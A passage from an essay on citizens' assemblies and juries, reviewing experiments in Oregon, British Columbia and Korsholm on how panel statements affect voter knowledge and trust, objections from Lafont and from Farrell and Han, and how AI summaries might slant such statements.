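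When the province held a second referendum on the proposal in 2009, the yes vote fell to 39 per cent. Warren and Gastil suggest that voters had forgotten the assembly and so could no longer rely on it. That may be right, but other things can change in four years, and people who followed the assembly closely in 2005 may have favoured reform anyway. Experiments can separate these explanations better.

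### Oregon voters who read the panel's statement

In 2010, nearly 70 per cent of Oregon voters supported a measure for mandatory minimum prison sentences. After studying it, a Citizens' Initiative Review panel of 24 voters opposed it by 21 votes to 3. Researchers showed the panel's one-page statement to some voters in an online experiment. Of those who read it, 40 per cent supported the measure, compared with two thirds of those who saw only the official information or nothing. Readers did not become more certain of their position, and were more likely to think they needed more information.

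This is a very large effect, but the page included the panel's vote as well as its findings and arguments, so some readers may have followed the 21 to 3 majority instead of weighing the arguments. Later statements left out the vote.

The effect in a real election also depends on how many people read the statement. In surveys, between 29 and 44 per cent of likely voters in Oregon said they had read the reviews' statements. If these readers reacted like the people in the experiment and nobody else changed their mind, support for the measure would have fallen from 67 per cent to between 55 and 59 per cent, which would still have been enough for it to pass.

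Later research measured voters' knowledge rather than their votes. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* combined experiments with 10,872 registered voters on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018, mostly in Oregon. Some voters read the panel's statement, and the rest read the official guide or nothing. All then judged whether claims about the measure were true and said how sure they were. Reading the statement improved scores, with larger gains among people who had more faith in deliberation.

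Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, describe the improvement as modest. They reanalysed the same data and found similar gains in most groups, but slightly smaller ones among ethnic minorities and in some income brackets. Neither distrust of deliberation nor differences in earlier knowledge explained these gaps. Democrats and Republicans learned roughly the same amount.

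Már and Gastil had earlier found that voters with less accurate beliefs gained more from reading a statement. In *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, they argue that facts from a mini-public can prompt voters to reflect instead of defending their side. If so, the people most misled by AI-mediated information could also benefit most. But the experiments tested people on claims from the panels' own statements, soon after they had read them. A statement could spread a mistake as effectively as it spreads accurate information.

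Trust may be the harder problem. In surveys, Oregon voters trusted the reviews' judgement more than their state legislature's. But *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, which reports experiments in three American states, found that people were on average uncertain about mini-publics or leaned towards distrust. Telling them about specific features of the design did not make the panels seem more legitimate. This poses a difficulty for Warren and Gastil's theory that those features give people good reason to trust a mini-public. Organisers may therefore fail to win people's trust by explaining the lottery.

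### A citizens' jury in a divided Finnish municipality

Korsholm, on Finland's west coast, has about 19,000 residents, most of whom speak Swedish. In 2019 it held an advisory referendum on merging with the larger, mostly Finnish-speaking city of Vaasa. The bitter campaign led to harassment and threats. Setälä, Christensen and colleagues organised a citizens' jury there on the Oregon model, which they describe in *Deliberative Mini-publics Facilitating Voter Knowledge and Judgement* (2020). Over two weekends, 21 residents questioned experts and politicians from both sides. The jury wrote a statement of eight key findings and three arguments for and against the merger, without recommending either option, and the researchers posted it to every voter.

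A week before publication, the researchers sent the statement and a survey to 500 randomly chosen residents, and the survey alone to another 500. To make sure nobody in the second group had seen the statement, they discarded late replies, which left 97 people in the first group and 77 in the second.

Readers scored 3.4 points higher on a 40-point test of facts about the merger, a fairly large difference given the standard deviation of 5.5. But the test also gave more points for confident answers, so somebody who moved from "probably true" to "definitely true" on three correct claims would gain three points without learning anything new. Readers also felt more competent to decide, and reported spending more time thinking about the other side's concerns.

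The same survey asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted various sources of information about the merger. *Beyond polarization and selective trust* (Setälä, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) compared the ratings of people who intended to vote yes with those of people who intended to vote no.

| Source | Trust among yes voters | Trust among no voters |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians for the merger | 6.4 | 2.6 |
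| Politicians against the merger | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Independent experts | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Civil servants | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Local media | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Citizens' jury | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The jury was the only source that both sides trusted about equally, but neither side trusted it very much. "Yes" voters trusted the experts more, and "no" voters preferred the civil servants and the politicians who agreed with them. Reading the statement generally raised people's trust in the other sources too. The exception was "no" voters' trust in politicians who wanted the merger.

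In a survey after the referendum, 76 per cent of respondents said they had read the statement, and 72 per cent of those readers found it trustworthy. But only about a quarter of those invited replied, and people who had read the statement were probably more likely to answer. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to have read it, the share of everyone invited who had read it would be about 48 per cent. That is still impressive for a jury with no official status. Korsholm is small, though, its newspapers covered the jury closely, and the merger mattered to almost everyone. A national assembly on road charges would struggle to get as much attention.

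### Correcting a false belief

The belief that road charges closed a third of the shops is a different problem, because most people already hold it and would have to give it up. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers tested whether people accept a correction from experts more readily if a mini-public endorses it. They ran two experiments in the United States, with 2,168 people in total, and one in Ireland, with 1,125. The endorsement helped significantly, but a correction that explicitly said scientists agreed worked just as well without the endorsement.

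If researchers agree about shop closures, the government could say so instead of paying for an assembly. An assembly's endorsement might do more where experts disagree, or where much of the public distrusts them, but this hasn't been tested.

The broader evidence is thin. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, of how mini-publics affect the wider public and, in the long term, their own members. They judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative. Saude (2025) cites the pandemic experiments but still found limited and mixed evidence that telling people about a mini-public's results works. The more encouraging findings also come from a small group of researchers, so tests by other teams would be valuable. Gastil, for example, helped develop the theory, co-wrote much of the Oregon research, and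 advised on the Korsholm experiment.

### When an AI system summarises the report

Many people will learn of the road-charging report only from a chatbot's answer or the top of a page of search results. The experiments in Oregon and Korsholm did not test this situation, because their participants read the panel's own words.

An AI summary could slant a jury's balanced page on road charges by keeping all three arguments for them but only one of the three against. It might also mix the jury's findings with a lobby group's claims without attributing either. Readers would then lose their reason to trust the findings, which depends on knowing who wrote them.

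Researchers could measure this by adding a third group to the Korsholm experiment. One group would read the statement, another would read an AI summary of it, and the third would read neither. If people learned only half as much from the summary as from the statement, they would score 1.7 points lower on the same test. With about 170 people in each group, the researchers would have a four in five chance of detecting that difference. They should also ask readers which side they thought the jury favoured, because a summary can report the facts accurately and still give the wrong impression of how the jury leaned.

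Until someone runs such a test, organisers have good reason to copy Korsholm and post every household a one-page statement, which is short enough to read without a summary. Organisers who already check popular chatbots each week for slanted answers could add questions about the report, though any corrections would reach only some of the people who had seen the mistakes.

### Does trust replace people's own judgement?

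The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving mini-publics this much influence. In Jacquet and Van der Does's summary, she worries that focusing on small forums could bypass discussion among the wider public and create a new elite detached from everyone else. Voters who simply follow a panel's recommendation haven't judged the question themselves.

Her objection is especially serious for a proposal meant to protect independent judgement. A voter who supports road charges because the assembly did is no better able to explain why than one who supports them because a chatbot recommended them. The voter might answer that the assembly's members are people like her. They were when they were chosen by lottery, but they have since spent weeks hearing evidence she hasn't heard, and they may have changed their minds for reasons she would reject.

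Warren and Gastil reply that deciding whom to trust is itself a judgement, which people can make well or badly. Nobody can investigate everything, so the alternative to trusting an assembly is often trusting a party, a newspaper or a chatbot. Ársælsson and Gastil add that the Oregon review gives voters information and leaves the decision to them.

The evidence supports this reply for statements that leave the conclusion open. In Korsholm the jury recommended nothing, and readers thought more about the other side's concerns. British Columbia fits Lafont's description better, because many voters there seem to have backed a system they barely understood because of who had proposed it. Citizens' assemblies write recommendations, as British Columbia's did, so we can't assume that the results from Korsholm and Oregon's later reviews apply to them. The road-charging assembly could publish a page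 of facts and arguments for both sides a week before its recommendations, to give people a chance to form their own view.

### Assemblies go home, organisations stay

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han raise a different objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to random selection and deliberation. They think people mostly work out what they want as members of lasting groups, such as parties, movements and civic associations. These groups bargain with each other year after year, and the losers accept a defeat because they expect another chance. An assembly that meets for a few weekends cannot give them that expectation.

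They describe ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and rural organisers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while the Muslim groups and some rural members supported the ruling. The coalition could easily have split, but its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday, and its leaders for three hours a month, to practise settling such conflicts. The coalition stayed together, and the next year it helped to win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

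Their other example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families argued for a decade over an algorithm that would affect who lived, and reached a rough consensus that most of them could accept. They had strong interests in the outcome, which would count as a source of bias in an assembly chosen by lottery. Farrell and Han think the group was effective because it had to reconcile those interests.

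British Columbia offers some support for their argument, because its assembly had dissolved long before the proposal went back to the voters in 2009. The road-charging assembly could have the same problem. If a minister quietly drops the exemption for home carers two years later, the 100 members will have gone back to their lives, but a carers' union would notice and could threaten to campaign against the government.

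Farrell and Han admit that lasting groups also have faults. Such groups see only part of a problem, and civic associations in 1920s Germany helped the Nazis to rise. People who are not organised into groups, such as the night-shift workers who would pay the most in road charges, also have little voice when groups bargain, though a lottery can at least give them seats.

Farrell and Han still accept that citizens' juries can play an "important subsidiary role", and think that longer-lasting assemblies would plausibly do better because members would develop shared commitments. But members who serve for years are easier for lobbyists to find and have more time to acquire interests of their own. A more modest step would be to pay a few members to reconvene every six months, when the government reports on its progress, and say publicly which promises the government has kept. The carers' union could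 then use their verdict in its campaign.
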